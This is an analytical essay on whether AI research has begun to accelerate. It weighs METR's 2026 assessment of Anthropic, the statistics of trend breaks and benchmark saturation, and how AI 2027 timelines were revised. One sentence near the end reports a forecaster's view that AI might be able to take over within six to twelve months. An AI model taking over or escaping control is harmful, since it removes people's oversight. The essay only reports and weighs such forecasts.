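Both grades relied mostly on public information, which arrives late if a company uses its best models privately before releasing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to detect a trend break as it happens, using data from inside the company where it might be starting.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic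 provided free use of its models.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many tests into one score for each model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, puts Anthropic's version at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method behind it, item response theory, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

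1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models therefore don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

METR fitted one straight line to AECI scores from before October 2025 and another to later scores. The second slope was 1.9 times the first, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted about equally well.

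When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the break look larger than it is. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which is compatible with a real doubling.

METR based its conclusion on more than this index, but outsiders can't examine the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The published evidence alone gives a range from almost no change to nearly a threefold speed-up, though a reader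 who trusts METR can reasonably accept a figure near two.

### A slope from a handful of models

Even with every number public, a new slope would be hard to measure, because companies release only a few important models a year. If scores scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the slope is

*s* / √(sum of (*t* − average *t*)²)

where *t* is the date of each model. The sum in the formula depends strongly on how far apart the dates are. Suppose the old trend was 14 points a year, the new one is exactly twice as steep, and each score is typically off by two points. Six evenly spaced models then give the following results.

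| Period the six models cover | 95% range for the new slope, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| 6 months | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 12 months | 1.7 to 2.3 |

After three months, an analyst can't rule out that progress has slowed. These ranges are also too narrow, because they assume the analyst knows the old slope exactly, knows when the break happened and is right to draw a straight line.

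The shape of a change in trend is hard to identify early. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend by Anthropic's calculation, or about five months of progress at the old rate. This could be the start of a steeper line or a single jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If the old trend was 14 points a year, a five-point jump followed by that slope would produce a gain of about 28 points in the first year, about the same as a doubled slope with no jump. After three years, the two projections would be more than ten points apart.

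Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could believe in a jump followed by the old rate of progress. Data from newer, unreleased models make that view hard to defend, and including them raised the estimated change in slope from about 1.7 to 1.9. The added data don't rule out a smaller jump combined with a smaller increase in slope.

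In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, predicted four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the early data and tested it on the later data, then added one more point to the early data and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several accelerating curves predicted the later data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

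Different analyses of the same index can also find different breaks. One by Epoch AI finds that the index's best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis starts from the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and finds a rise of 14 points a year, 2.3 times the six points a year for models without reasoning.

A total can also appear to accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this pattern in AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic's grew tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if one company's revenue starts at 9 and triples every year, and another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every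 year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

### When the test gets too easy

Tests measure ability less precisely as models approach full marks. For example, suppose two models take a test of 100 equally hard questions, and their abilities differ by one unit in the formula above, with *a* equal to 1. If the weaker model's ability equals the questions' difficulty, the expected scores are 50 and 73. Luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the 23-point gap is easy to see. If the weaker model's ability is four units above the questions' difficulty, the expected scores are 98.2 and 99.3, and luck typically moves the weaker model's score by 1.3 points, more than the 1.1-point gap.

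METR's time horizon estimates had this problem early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months, so the measurement can't show whether the model came a few months early or late. Anthropic had a similar problem in August. It said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but was less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

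Harder tests restore some of the precision, but an analyst then has to connect the new scale to the old one. If they underestimate how hard the new questions are, they will also underestimate the rate of progress, and vice versa. Different assumptions about difficulty can therefore move METR's estimate from 1.1 to 2.9 even when the scores stay the same.

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AECI mainly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a doubled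 pace on that index doesn't establish that the pace has also doubled in the kind of work that might matter most for research.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

*AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described trying many more ideas because AI could set up experiments that used to take a day or two.

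The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, the best models in the industry should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's models have sped up only once.

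This explanation fits the 1.4 for all developers rather well, but it doesn't explain why METR, which saw much more data, came to a different view. The reason may be in the redacted evidence. The two explanations also lead to different forecasts, because a late benefit from reasoning models gives a steeper line that stays straight, while research feedback should keep making the line steeper.

If METR is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and only algorithmic progress has sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, with algorithmic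 progress proportional to √(labour × computing power), then going two to three times as fast with the same chips takes four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal polls. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of how much AI tools help them, so the agreement is mildly encouraging at best.

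The calculation depends heavily on how well researchers can make up for a lack of chips. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, so a threefold improvement would be impossible without more computing power for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this extra computing power is a likely driver of the acceleration, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out. METR's estimate is therefore evidence against the tightest bottlenecks in AI research only if its 80% figure is roughly right. Anyone who already believes in those bottlenecks has a reason to doubt that figure.

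### From behind schedule to five months ahead

The AI Futures Project responded within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's doubling with its 80% figure and concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 = 1.74.) In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress by that much about five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

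Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the update's authors now thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development significantly. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several methods supported the change.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
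| Main model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste continue in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks continue to rise | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up continue to grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |

One reason a scenario can be behind schedule in August and ahead in November is that the two grades measured different things. The August grade averaged many quantities, including revenue and computing power. The November comparison used only the speed-up that AI causes, which had been well behind the other measures in August. METR's data changed the estimate of that speed-up.

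The grades also measure total progress since April 2025, whereas the speed-up measures the current pace. Progress can therefore be behind the scenario's schedule and still be moving faster than the scenario predicted. Under research feedback, the current pace matters more for the forecast, and stretching the scenario's dates by a constant multiplier leaves it out.

Finally, the uncertainty is large enough to reverse the comparison. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of only 1.3. Taking 80% of that on the same scale gives 1.23, which would probably put real progress behind the scenario again. The group's forecasts had already swung before METR's report. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April.

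The 4% deserves more attention than the five months. When a model gives an event so low a chance and a measurement then indicates that it has happened, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone fully trusts the model, and thinks METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The chance that it is true is then

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 14%

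If METR would be wrong that way only 5% of the time, the chance is 40%. The forecasters therefore had to trust their model somewhat less to become confident in the speed-up, and they did begin looking for its flaws. They called that analysis highly preliminary. February 2027 is therefore the weakest date in the table, because it comes from the same model with nearly all of its simulations discarded. The simpler extrapolations don't have that problem, though most of them rely on the same company's data.

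Others also changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, who once expected a slow takeoff with years of warning, now thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were revising their views too quickly.

### Other forecasts with a record

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that begins in 2022. The *AI 2027* website credits it with foreseeing, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, models that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. At least one of its predictions was too slow. It had AI matching human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in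 an online league in 2022.

This is a good record, and few people were writing anything as specific in 2021. But the list on the author's own website counts only successes, and a grade would also have to count failures. The story also ends in 2026, before any takeoff, so it shows that Kokotajlo can follow a fast trend for five years but is little evidence that he can predict a break.

Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who does the grading. In 1999 he made well over a hundred predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade a similar list, they found a little over 40% true or mostly true. Kurzweil was right to expect rapid progress in computing, but he inferred from it that the economy would expand continuously over the ten years to 2009, and that period ended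 in the worst recession since the 1930s.

Participants in the 2025 AI forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half the revenue those companies actually earned. *AI 2027* also overestimated the score on the same test and slightly underestimated revenue. Forecasters using different methods made errors in the same direction, and the benchmark they had watched most closely was a poor guide to what customers would pay for.

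Forecasts can also be too cautious about capabilities. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of being under 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. She had started from the long-run trend and adjusted only a little for signs of a faster trend.

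### Does a good start support the ending?

The early part of *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends, and a writer who expected no break from them would have extended many of the same ones. Success in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that the break is coming. Suppose a reader gives the break a 20% chance, and thinks results like those of 2025 had a 60% chance if the break is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. Those results should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only 23%.

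A prediction that only one side makes is far more informative. Suppose a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up by late 2026 had a 50% chance if the break is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Observing it with certainty would raise the same 20% probability of a break to 56%. One uncertain measurement of research speed could therefore reasonably outweigh a spreadsheet of grades, although the reader has to discount it for the chance that METR is mistaken.

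Accurate early predictions can still indirectly support a scenario's ending. A writer who correctly predicts revenue, coding agents and the size of training runs probably understands the industry, which is some reason to take the rest of the scenario seriously. That reason weakens once the scenario depends on things the writer has never observed, such as what a hundred thousand automated researchers could discover in a month.

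Even a confirmed acceleration in AI research supports only the next part of the scenario. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't bear on the later step from automated researchers to AI that surpasses experts in every field. That step might require data from outside AI research, which faster coding doesn't provide, so someone who already expected progress to stall at that step has no reason to change their mind.

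*AI 2027* predicts that AI will make research at the leading company ten times faster by June 2027. This prediction can soon help distinguish research feedback from a one-off gain. If the speed-up is still only about twofold by then, the scenario will be far behind schedule, regardless of revenue and benchmark scores.

Smaller changes will be harder to detect in time. Suppose the slope of a capability index rises by half, from 28 to 42 points a year, and an analyst compares six models from the half-year before the change with six from the half-year after it. With the same noise as before, the difference is only about twice its standard error. The analyst could barely detect it after six months, when two-thirds of the story's nine-month takeoff could be over.
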